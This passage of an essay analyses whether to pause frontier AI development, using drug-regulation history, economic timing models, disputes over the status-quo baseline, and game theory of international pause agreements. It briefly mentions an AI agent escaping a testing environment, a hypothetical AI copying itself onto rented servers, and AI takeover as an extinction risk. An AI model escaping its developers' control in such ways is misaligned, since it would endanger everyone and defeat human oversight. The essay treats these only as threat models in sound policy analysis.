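Economists made a similar argument about drug regulation decades ago. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in countries where it was sold. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a new drug works before selling it. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that this law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and had cost patients more than it saved them. When the agency approved timolol for heart attack survivors in 1981 and predicted that it would save thousands of lives a year, critics asked how many survivors had died while officials deliberated.

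The critics thought officials would be too slow because an official who approves the next thalidomide will lose her career, but nobody will blame her for holding up the next timolol. Journalists can interview the victims of a bad drug, but people who die because a good drug is late usually never learn that it existed, and neither do their families. A legislator voting on an AI pause would be in much the same position regarding the medical advances it delayed.

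But the critics had much better evidence than Andreessen or Barnett. Timolol existed, a large trial had shown that it worked, and a statistician could estimate the deaths from each month of delay. Nobody can name the drugs that a paused model would have found. Regulators can also withdraw a drug, and most of its risk falls on patients who can refuse to take it, whereas a company that builds a dangerous AI would be risking everybody's life.

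The drug-approval precedent is a good argument for counting the deaths from delay, but a weaker one for ignoring the risks of speed. Most critics of slow approval wanted regulators to weigh both kinds of mistake, and few wanted companies to sell untested drugs. A commenter on Piper's article cited medicine for the opposite purpose, saying that people accept this compromise all the time. Ethical rules slow down clinical trials, and governments restrict research in which virologists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. The precedent also suggests that if trials are the bottleneck, someone who wants to save lives soon may do more good by speeding up trials than by fighting a pause.

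### What delay could cost in safety

Some opponents of a pause argue that delay would make AI itself more dangerous, because people learn about a technology's harms by using it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarizes a model of this by Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto. Gans was responding to Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, whose model favors a slow rollout because information about harms arrives while society waits. Gans calls learning while waiting "lab learning" and thinks it unlikely to reveal harms such as misinformation, disruption to schools and job losses, which become visible only when many people use the technology.

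Suppose a technology is worth 10 units a year for ten years, but there is a 50% chance that it also does 30 units of damage a year, for a net loss of 20 a year. If society adopts it at once and can withdraw it after a year, the first year is worth −5 on average. The remaining nine years are worth 45 on average, because society keeps the technology only if it turns out to be harmless. The total is 40, and it can change in three ways.

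- Researchers can discover the harm in a laboratory during a one-year pause. Society skips the bad first year and the pause is worth 45, so pausing is better.
- Nobody can discover the harm without deployment. After the pause, society faces the same gamble with one fewer year to enjoy the winnings, and the total is 35. Pausing is worse.
- Nobody can discover the harm without deployment, and nobody can withdraw the technology afterward. Adoption is now worth −50, and society should not adopt it at all.

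Gans stresses that his argument for moving faster is much weaker if a rollout cannot be reversed. Human extinction would be irreversible, so his model is a serious objection to pausing AI to prevent classroom cheating or misinformation, but a weak objection to pausing it to prevent extinction.

Barnett makes a broader version of the argument. Airplanes, elevators and anesthesia became safe, he writes, because engineers and doctors saw what went wrong in ordinary use and fixed it, and he expects AI to follow the same path. But a plane crash leaves people alive to investigate it, and a failure of superintelligence might not. For the argument to cover superintelligence, developers would have to learn from the failures of weaker models how to prevent such failures in stronger ones. Some lessons probably carry over, such as how an agent escapes a testing environment. One of the main disagreements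 between the two sides is whether enough of them do.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. One is a build-up of unused computing power. Suppose chipmakers double the available computing power every year (again an invented rate) and a pause stops companies from training new models for three years. When it ends, a company can train with eight times as much computing power as before. Models would then improve more suddenly than they would have without the pause, and people would miss the chance to adapt to the intermediate versions.

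A critic of the paper replied that a proper pause would also stop work on chips and algorithms. That would prevent the build-up, but governments would need to control far more of the economy, and Bostrom separately worries that the institutions needed to enforce a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. A broader pause leaves a smaller build-up, but it is harder to enforce, more expensive and more restrictive of freedom. The critic thinks the threat to freedom is exaggerated, since governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without having created a global dictatorship.

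Another item on the list is that a pause would delay more advanced systems that could reduce both the misuse of existing AI and threats unrelated to AI. For example, a stronger model might help software companies find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them. The critic asked why anyone should expect stronger AI to prevent more danger than it creates when nobody knows how to control superintelligence. A system only slightly better than today's may well prevent more danger than it creates. For superintelligence, the answer depends on the likelihood of catastrophe, on which the two sides already disagree.

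Several other items describe pauses that fail because some countries cheat, work moves underground or the military gets an exemption. These are reasons to doubt that governments would carry out a pause well, but they don't show that delay itself makes AI more dangerous.

Opponents of pausing also say that theoretical safety research before 2020, when there were no general-purpose models to study, achieved very little. During a pause today, researchers could still study the very capable models that already exist, but the best test of a safety method is on the system it has to control. For this reason, Bostrom favors moving quickly until developers can build AI with general human-level ability, then pausing briefly before they fully deploy it.

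### Whether enforcing a pause harms anyone

On LessWrong, another commenter objected to Barnett's phrase "grave harm". He argued that nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before she would have discovered a cure, or an agency for refusing her a grant. A cancer patient might be angry with them, but in the commenter's view they have not harmed him. The patient can sue a factory whose emissions gave him cancer, because the factory did harm him.

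Barnett answered that someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head and stops her from saving a patient's life has harmed the patient. He argued that a government that forcibly prevents AI companies from speeding up medicine also harms patients, and that this is very different from a person choosing not to contribute. If someone stopped a cure from being developed and he then died of cancer, he said, it would make no difference to him that they called it a "foregone benefit".

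The commenter agreed about the gunman but denied that force was what made the case a harm. He argued that a surgeon who walks out during an operation and leaves the patient to die also does harm, though no force is involved. Someone who forces a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but not the people who would have benefited from her discoveries. Barnett said he did not see why it mattered who could sue, because he was asking whether a death was a harm worth preventing. The commenter conceded that he had been sloppy. He wrote that a person who dies of cancer does suffer a harm, but that the disease, not the person who slowed the research, is responsible for it.

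The cases differ in three respects, and an enforced pause matches none of them exactly.

| Case | Does someone stop a willing helper? | Did the patient already have a claim to this help? | Does someone create the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factory emits a carcinogen | No | No | Yes |
| A gunman stops a surgeon | Yes | Yes | No |
| A surgeon walks out mid-operation | No | Yes | Partly, since she has cut the patient open |
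| A scientist retires before the cure | No | No | No |
| A government enforces a pause | Yes | Doubtful | No |

Like the gunman, an enforced pause stops people who want to work. This makes it worse for patients than a company's own decision to slow down, which is more like the scientist's retirement. The commenter's closest case to a pause is the scientist forced to retire, and it is less clear than he suggested. If a government banned insulin research out of spite, diabetics could reasonably say that the government had wronged them, even though no particular scientist owed them a discovery. People seem to have some claim against others blocking their rescue without a good reason.

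But a good reason for stopping the surgeon changes the case. Suppose her equipment is faulty, so operating has a 10% chance of causing an explosion that kills everyone in the hospital. A guard who stops her also uses force against a willing helper, and the patient dies. Most people would call the death a terrible result of the guard's decision, but few would call him a murderer. If he had invented the danger, or had treated a one-in-a-billion risk as serious, they would judge him more like the gunman.

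So the stronger claim can't be settled without the risk estimates. Barnett, whose support for acceleration depends on those estimates, has written that delaying AI by a year would be clearly worthwhile if it made extinction ten percentage points less likely. In that case he would presumably not say that the officials who enforced the delay were doing grave harm, though just as many patients would die waiting as in a delay that didn't reduce the risk.

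The commenter's last objection was to the word "harm". He argued that people expect a stronger justification for a policy that harms someone than for one that fails to help, so calling a pause a harm puts an extra burden on its supporters before anyone has compared the outcomes. He noted that Bostrom is careful to write about the "cost" of delay. He would accept "cost in lives", but he pointed out that even this phrase treats the speaker's preferred policy as the default and measures the alternative against it. Barnett's baseline is a world in which AI companies keep going unless somebody stops them. Someone whose baseline was a world in which nobody may build a dangerous technology without permission would describe the same pause as a decision not to grant that permission.

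## What counts as the baseline

Barnett and his critic could each call their own baseline the status quo, because the phrase has at least four meanings in this dispute. It can mean the present state of the world, in which no superintelligence exists; the present trend, in which AI capabilities rise every month; the present rules, under which companies may build AI; or a forecast of what will happen if a particular actor does nothing.

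| Meaning of "the status quo" | Pausing | Building |
|---|---|---|
| Present state: no superintelligence exists | Inaction that preserves it, since engineers start no new training run | Action that changes it |
| Present trend: capabilities rise every month | Action that changes it, since somebody has to stop the rise | Inaction that preserves it, since the public lets the work run on |
| Present rules: companies may build | Action that changes them if a government orders the pause; inaction that preserves them if a company simply stops | Inaction that preserves them, since legislators leave the law alone |
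| Forecast if one company does nothing: its rivals build | Inaction that preserves the forecast | Action that changes it, perhaps only slightly |
| Forecast if a government does nothing: companies build | Action that changes the forecast | Inaction that preserves it |

Three rows of the table list building AI as inaction, although thousands of engineers are doing the building in each case. Those rows describe what the public or a legislature does, and someone who says "let AI develop" is usually thinking of the public or legislature rather than the engineers.

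Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, treated the trend as the baseline when he told CNN in June 2026 that the industry was like a car in which "all I have is a gas pedal", as Quartz reported. In this image, the car normally keeps moving and stopping it requires a brake that nobody has installed, although a car with only a gas pedal also slows down when the driver eases off the gas.

The trend also depends on how far back one looks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote, the length of tasks that models can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, rather than every seven as before. In a year, task length would grow eightfold at the current rate and about 3.3-fold at the older one. A government that slowed AI to the older rate could say it was restoring the normal pace, while its critics could say it was cutting progress by more than half.

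The rules are a little clearer as a baseline, and using them explains how Sacks can welcome a company that slows down voluntarily and still oppose a law that requires it to. But "companies may build" only roughly describes the rules in a country whose government took two of Anthropic's models out of use for weeks.

### Whether stopping a technology holds society still

People who choose the present state as their baseline may assume that a halt would preserve it. David Manheim calls this a fallacy in *Safe Stasis Fallacy* (2024). He takes his description of the error, a "propensity to treat technological stagnation as safer than technological acceleration", from Louis Anslow, curator of the Pessimists Archive, along with the example of nuclear power. Opponents of nuclear plants did not campaign for coal, but where they delayed the plants, utilities burned more coal to meet growing demand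 for electricity.

Manheim himself applies this idea to AI. If companies stopped improving their models today, he argues, people would still use the existing ones to spread disinformation and automate office work. Better evidence for this is available now than he had in 2024. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a security program, and that people now struggle to patch them fast enough. The company expects major changes in the world even if AI capabilities stop improving.

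The nuclear example predates the post. Sunstein used it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) to illustrate "substitute risks", the dangers that regulation creates or increases by pushing people toward something else. He qualified his claim that a ban would increase the use of fossil fuels with the phrase "in light of current options". Solar power was one alternative, but it was expensive at the time. The harm done by refusing a technology depends on what is available to replace it, and a country that turns down a nuclear plant today has better choices than one that did so in 1975.

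It is less obvious what would replace frontier AI than that coal would replace nuclear power. If companies stopped training frontier models, customers would mostly use existing models more or hire people, and neither seems likely to be as dangerous as superintelligence. Diseases that better AI might have cured would continue, but the lost cures are a foregone benefit, which Sunstein treats separately from substitute risk. The closest match to coal would be a less careful developer who takes over the work, and that comparison is only as strong as the evidence that such a developer exists.

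A commenter on the post who had worked in regulation in both industries thought that nuclear energy became so safe partly because campaigners had opposed it and regulators had responded. If so, it is unfair to compare coal with today's safe reactors and blame the campaigners for the whole difference. Manheim replied that he was not comparing safety in the two industries, only pointing to the same mistake in both.

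The example supports that modest claim. It shows that restraint can have victims whom its supporters overlook, but not that restraint has more victims than speed. Manheim agrees. He describes the choice as a "risk-risk tradeoff" and says that someone who accepts his argument could still want to shut AI down. Not everyone who wants a pause commits the fallacy, either. The signers of the 2023 letter, for example, expected society to spend the pause adapting to the AI it already had.

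Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has defended a more ambitious version, which *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth* discusses. Suppose humanity is passing through a dangerous period that ends once technology has advanced far enough. Moving faster raises the risk each year but shortens the period. With invented figures, a risk of 1% a year for 30 years adds up to a 26% chance of catastrophe, while 2% a year for 10 years adds up to 18%.

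The post's author doubts that this holds if present risk is low and peak risk is very high, as may be the case with AI. If waiting carries a risk of only 0.1% a year, the total risk would take about 200 years to reach 18%, which leaves plenty of time to look for a safer approach. The argument for speed is stronger if the danger from pandemics or nuclear war is already large and AI would reduce it.

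### If someone else would build it anyway

The same former regulator compared technical progress to the tide, which comes in whatever people decide. Manheim answered that public pressure seemed to have stopped progress in nuclear power. Nuclear power therefore illustrates both the harm of stopping a technology and the possibility of doing so, although nuclear plants are easier to stop than AI research because they are large and need licenses. *What if we just didn't build AGI* similarly objects that some people treat the arrival of human-level AI as an axiom and discuss when it will come, how disruptive it will be and whether anyone can align it.

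People inside AI companies use the same idea to argue for continuing. If one company stops, they reason, another will build nearly the same system at nearly the same time, so stopping achieves nothing. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Anthropic adds that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up, in which case staying in the race would benefit the public.

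These arguments use a forecast of what others would do as the baseline. That is reasonable for a person deciding where to put their effort, since there is little point in making a sacrifice that changes nothing. But the claim that somebody else would build it "anyway" depends on an estimate of how much later they would do so. Leaders may understate that delay because followers learn from them and would be slower without their work.

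Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with a leading country and a follower. The follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and by copying, which closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts when the gap is *G*, the follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ* months, where *u* = *δG* ÷ *a*

Here *u* is the ratio of copying to original research at the moment of the halt. A follower that copied nothing would need six months to close a six-month lead. One that copied would slow down as it approached the halted leader, because it would have less left to copy. With *u* at about 3.9, so that copying accounts for 80% of the follower's progress, closing the same lead would take 12 months.

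Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, took the 12 months and the six-month lead from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated how much copying they imply. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. But if copying matters as much as the scenario Gan used implies, a leader that keeps going because a rival is progressing also speeds up that rival.

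The forecast that others would build AI anyway has a second weakness when several developers rely on it. Suppose five companies each say that the other four would carry on. Each is right, because the others are making the same choice for the same reason. But the five together cannot use this excuse, because they would be predicting their own conduct. A group can use the forecast only if developers outside it would carry on, so a group that includes everyone able to build cannot use it.

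### One company, one country, or everyone

A pause can therefore achieve different things depending on who is deciding, even if the engineers stop the same work for the same number of months.

For a single company deciding whether to pause, the baseline is an industry that continues without it. If a rival is one month behind and, as in Gan's scenario, catching up takes twice as long as the lead, the company could pause for two months before losing first place. Anthropic writes that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who the front-runner is. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion. It had made an internal pledge to halt if conditions became dangerous, and Quartz cites a Bloomberg report that it walked the pledge back. Still, the conclusion seems roughly right when rivals are close.

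For a single country, the baseline is a world in which foreign developers continue, which is why politicians who oppose a pause talk so much about China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither defected than if both did. Gan illustrates this with invented payoffs.

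| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| **This country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **This country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

A government that expects its rival to advance will also advance, because it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. If it expects the rival to pause, it still advances, because it gets 3.2 instead of 2.5. If the two governments decide together, they pause, because each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both advance. The payoffs are the same throughout, but a joint decision is a choice between a different pair of outcomes.

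But "futile" is too strong a word for a unilateral pause. In Gan's simulation, the probability of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both do. The leader gets most of the safety benefit by pausing alone because its safety research continues during the halt, but it would lose its lead by the twelfth month. A joint pause can last longer, and one of 24 months reduces the probability to 7%.

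Gan does not offer the scenario behind these figures as an estimate. The figures depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish developing its AI ends the danger from the other country's program, perhaps by a defensive intervention. Without that assumption, the 24-month joint pause leaves the probability at 79%, because the follower restarts and runs the same risks later. A pause would then have to last until the follower was safe too.

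If all developers act together, the baseline is the race they would otherwise run, but each needs proof that the others have stopped. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI system escapes its developers and copies itself onto rented servers. The international community deletes the copies and recognizes that the ideal response would be to stop further development, but the American and Chinese governments each worry that the other will continue. Without verification, both governments again face the prisoner's dilemma.

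Scher and colleagues propose to solve this by measuring computation. Their agreement would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval for those above 10²², and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 advanced chips or their equivalent outside monitored facilities. They would include every country because they expect the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. They admit that their plan would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and creating some openings for authoritarian rule.

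Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* calls this kind of coordination an extremely complex process of arms control.

With Gan's payoffs, about a 32% chance of detecting a secret program in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, although a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time. The harder problem is that the baseline moves during the pause, because computing power keeps growing while the permitted models stay the same. A secret program could therefore reach the frontier faster every month. In Gan's example, the time it would need falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two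 years. Deterring a secret program becomes more expensive as that time shrinks, and after 18.9 months monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth to the countries paying for it. Halving the price of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months.

### Who has to prove what

Because the forecasts are so uncertain, the two sides often argue about who bears the burden of proof. The answer sets the baseline, which is the option that prevails when neither side can prove its case. Suppose competent experts put the risk from a new model anywhere between 0.1% and 20%, and no available test can narrow the range. On that evidence, the model would be blocked if its builders had to prove it safe, but released if regulators had to prove it dangerous.

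The precautionary principle is the best-known rule of the first type. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Proactionary Principle* traces it to a nineteenth-century German idea that each generation should conserve forests so that the next has as much wood, which makes the present state a literal baseline. Its modern versions differ in strength. The 1992 Rio Declaration says only that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The stronger 1998 Wingspread Declaration places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. Hunt and Yampolskiy rely on a standard close to Wingspread's when they demand positive proof that superintelligence is safe.

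Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but rejects the strong one because it forbids every option. It would prohibit both releasing an untested drug and withholding a useful one, since either may kill people. It would likewise prohibit both building frontier AI and pausing it. Bostrom similarly argues that no option, including waiting, is free of risk. In Sunstein's view, the strong version seems to give guidance only because people take the status quo as their baseline without realizing it, so they notice what they would lose by changing it and overlook what they would gain.

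Defenders of precaution can reply that humanity could recover from a ten-year delay in medicine but not from extinction. Sunstein allows for this, since he thinks it sensible to give low-probability catastrophes careful attention and weigh them against other risks. But weighing risks requires estimates, and the strong precautionary principle appealed to people because it seemed to work without any.

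Max More, a philosopher in the transhumanist movement, which advocates enhancing human abilities through technology, proposed the opposite rule. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) holds that the freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity and that the burden of proof "therefore belongs to those who propose restrictive measures". It also argues that the precautionary principle biases institutions toward the status quo. That is true if the status quo means the present state of the world, but More's rule also protects a status quo, consisting of the present trend and the present rules.

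Under the rule, people should learn by acting, then repair or compensate for any damage, and put "known and proven threats" ahead of hypothetical ones. This suits pesticides and X-rays, but if superintelligence fails, there may be no survivors to learn from the failure, which is also the problem with Barnett's comparison with airplanes. An AI takeover would also remain hypothetical until it happened, so a regulator who had to wait for proof would get it too late.

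More partly anticipates the problem. His principle allows restrictions when a harm is both severe and significantly probable, and a 10% chance of human extinction, which Hubinger and others at Anthropic consider realistic, would presumably qualify. It also puts more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible harms before temporary ones. These two priorities conflict for AI, since cancer is certain and extinction is irreversible, and the principle does not rank them.

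Holbrook and Briggle (2013, *Knowing and acting*) observe that whether people prefer the precautionary or the proactionary principle probably depends on what they stand to gain or lose. In their example, energy companies benefit from producing more fossil fuel but bear only part of the contamination, while other people would rather wait until they know what it will do to their water. AI companies similarly stand to profit, but their employees would also die in an extinction. Patients with incurable diseases have reasons for haste that have nothing to do with profit.

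### What a baseline can settle

For someone who judges actions only by their outcomes, the baseline drops out. Let *P* be the value of everything that follows from a pause, *B* the value of everything that follows from building, and *S* the value of whichever status quo one prefers. Measured against that status quo, the pause gains *P* − *S* and building gains *B* − *S*. The difference between them is

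(*P* − *S*) − (*B* − *S*) = *P* − *B*

whatever *S* is. Barnett, who says he judges actions by their consequences, therefore has no need of a baseline. He can call a pause worse than building if the numbers support it, but calling it a "harm" adds nothing to his own case, because the word has extra force only for people who think that harming is worse than failing to help.

A claim of harm needs a baseline, because harming someone means making them worse off than they would be in some comparison case. The two obvious baselines both fail. One is what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a company releases a system that kills everyone, and a rival would have released an equally deadly one a week later. By this standard the company took only one week of life from each victim, which is an absurd measure of what it did to them. Expecting a rival to release such a system may make quitting look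 pointless, but it doesn't make the killing a minor harm.

The other possible baseline is how people were before the action. By this standard, the company clearly harms its victims, and a government that enforces a pause doesn't harm a cancer patient, who was already ill. But Barnett's gunman, who stops a surgeon from saving a dying patient, wouldn't harm the patient either, though almost everyone would say that he does.

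The victims' entitlements seem to be what matters in both cases. The public was entitled not to have a company risk people's lives, even if another company was about to do the same. The patient was entitled to have nobody interfere with the surgeon. The disputed questions about AI are whether people are entitled to stop others from exposing them to a risk of a given size, and whether patients are entitled to treatments that nobody has invented yet. Capability charts and forecasts can help establish what is normal or likely, but not what people are entitled to.

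## Comparing the outcomes of building now, later or never

People who judge options only by their outcomes can skip the dispute over baselines, but they still have to decide whose outcomes count and how much a delay would reduce the risk. In models built by several researchers, the best policy depends on those two inputs and ranges from waiting millions of years to launching superintelligence at once despite a high risk that it kills everyone.

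### If future generations count

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost if a civilization that will eventually settle other stars does so later. The supercluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion of these lives would be lost for every second of delay.

Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though this argument seems to favor the greatest possible haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so any realistic delay wastes a tiny share of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. If the resources last a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of the total, as does a one-percentage-point increase in the probability of extinction. He therefore argued that utilitarians, who want the greatest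 total well-being, should accept a delay of more than ten million years to make extinction one percentage point less likely.

The conclusion depends on treating a life that never begins as a loss like a life cut short. Barnett and many others reject this. The main alternative is a person-affecting view, on which outcomes are better or worse only because of how they affect particular people, here those now alive. In the same paper, Bostrom wrote that supporters of this view would have to weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of their dying in a catastrophe, and that they should care more about speed than other utilitarians do. He did not work out the balance between these risks until 2026.

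### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, circulated in 2023 and published in 2024, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk is worth taking for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of ending humanity. In this model, society should continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1% risk of losing one's life then cancels out a 10% gain in consumption for every year of that life.

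Economists value a year of life in the United States today at roughly $250,000, about six times average annual consumption of about $40,000. This ratio rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How quickly it rises depends on how fast the value of extra money falls.

If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra money falls somewhat faster, as many economists find more realistic, society should stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, society should not start, because a year of life would have to be worth less than five times a year's consumption and is already worth six.

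Jones also considers a single gamble in which adopting AI either succeeds or kills everyone immediately. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking. Risk aversion here measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. When it is near 1, each doubling of consumption adds about the same amount of well-being.

| Risk aversion | Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | Consumption becomes infinite | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
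|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, since there is a limit to how much good money can do a person. Longer lives justify much more risk because they and extinction risk are both measured in years of life, or "in the same units," as Jones puts it. This is a problem for anyone who defends acceleration mainly on the grounds of growth, and it helps explain why Andreessen and Barnett talk so much about medicine.

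When the future is given more weight in Jones's model, the acceptable risk shrinks toward zero if AI does not change death rates, as one would expect from *Astronomical Waste*. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would also live longer. The papers differ because Jones compares adopting AI now with never having it. Refusing the gamble therefore gives up the longer lives permanently, whereas Bostrom's 2003 utilitarian gives up only the years of delay.

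Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to let society pause first. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error that had made the code return a local optimum instead of the global one. After the correction, a pause was optimal in some cases.

### Russian roulette or surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky bypass operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Without surgery, the patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it accumulates. Surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death but, if it succeeds, gives the patient many years of better health. Bostrom answers the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by remarking that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too, within a few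 decades.

Bostrom's heart patient analogy fits individuals better than it fits humanity, which replaces its members as they die and is not terminally ill. It also exaggerates the urgency. His patient can expect to live for several months, while the average person now alive has about 40 years left. Someone with a condition that would kill them in 40 years might well wait for the surgeons to gain more practice.

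To compare launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, Bostrom assumes that its medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises the average person's life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%

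More generally, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching now raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and equal quality of life, the threshold is again 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the threshold would be 67%.

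These figures assume that everyone receives the treatments. Several readers of the paper doubted this, as one of Piper's readers had. If 10% of people gained 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the threshold would fall to 77%. If only 1% did, it would fall to 25%. Even 25% is well above the risk many AI researchers expect, so someone who wants only to maximize the life expectancy of people now alive would rarely choose "never". But few advocates of restraint propose never building superintelligence. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favor building it eventually, after a very long delay.

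### How long to wait

Launching now is harder to compare with launching later, when the technology may be safer. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone. It then gives the average person 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years of life. Waiting a year changes this in three ways.

- The person lives one more ordinary year, a gain of 1 year.
- The person has a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch and missing the 1,120 years, a loss of 28 years.
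- Safety research lowers the catastrophe probability, and each percentage point is worth 14 years.

So waiting is worthwhile if 14 times the number of points is more than 27, which means that the risk has to fall by more than about 1.9 points during the year. The same reasoning for any catastrophe probability *P* gives a general rule, which is to keep waiting while *P* falls each year by more than

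*m*₀ × (1 − *P*) − *m*₁

Bostrom's Appendix A gives the same rule in another form. He assumes that safety work reduces the risk at a constant proportional rate *r*, starting from *p*₀, and he finds the launch date that maximizes life expectancy:

*t*\* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

At that date *P* has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*). This follows from setting *rP*, the yearly fall in a risk that shrinks at rate *r*, equal to *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁. The table applies his formula to several cases.

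| Initial catastrophe probability | Risk falls by 5% of its value each year | By 10% | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No wait | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 18 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The optimal wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little when progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary when it is very fast. The risk can be very high even at the optimal launch time. If it starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its value each year, the best time to launch is after 8.8 years, when the risk is still 32%.

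Other assumptions move the dates without changing the pattern much. A discount rate of 3% a year, which makes centuries of future life count for less, lengthens the wait of 0.7 years to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is better as well as longer, the waits get shorter, but they stop shortening once the benefit is so large that the only remaining concern is to maximize the chance of reaching it.

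### The death rate in the model

Bostrom's 2.5% annual death rate has a larger effect. About 62 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76%. Bostrom's rate is about three times that because he assumes that the chance of dying is the same at every age. Most people die old, so few of those now alive will die next year, and their death rate will climb as they age.

Using an annual death rate of 0.76% doesn't change the 97% threshold, which depends only on the average of 40 years of remaining life, but it makes a short delay much easier to justify. If the probability of catastrophe is 20%, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.9 at Bostrom's rate.

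His model therefore overstates the harm of short delays. Suppose that the death rate starts at 0.76% and rises by 3.7% of its value each year, which keeps the average remaining life at 40 years. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best wait is a little over eight years instead of eight months. With an initial risk of 50%, it is about 15 years instead of 9. Bostrom describes the optimal delays as mostly modest, but eight years is much longer than many pause advocates have asked for. The correction does not justify a very long pause, because the death rate among people now alive eventually rises above 2.5%.

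Barnett reached a similar threshold with a simpler calculation. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, he supposed that AI had a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it. If AI-enabled medicine could have prevented 68 million deaths a year, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population, while lowering the risk of everyone dying by one percentage point. On those figures, a pause has to lower the risk by about 0.8 points a year to break even. The person he was debating agreed that a pause that lowered it by less than about one point a year would be a bad idea for someone who gives no weight to future lives, but expected a pause to achieve notably more than that.

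This is essentially the waiting rule with the real death rate and a small *P*. It assumes that AI would prevent every death. If AI would prevent only half of them, a pause would need to achieve only about 0.4 points a year. Barnett's threshold is much less demanding than the one that follows from Bostrom's death rate, although Barnett opposes a pause more strongly than Bostrom does. He doubts that a pause would reach it.

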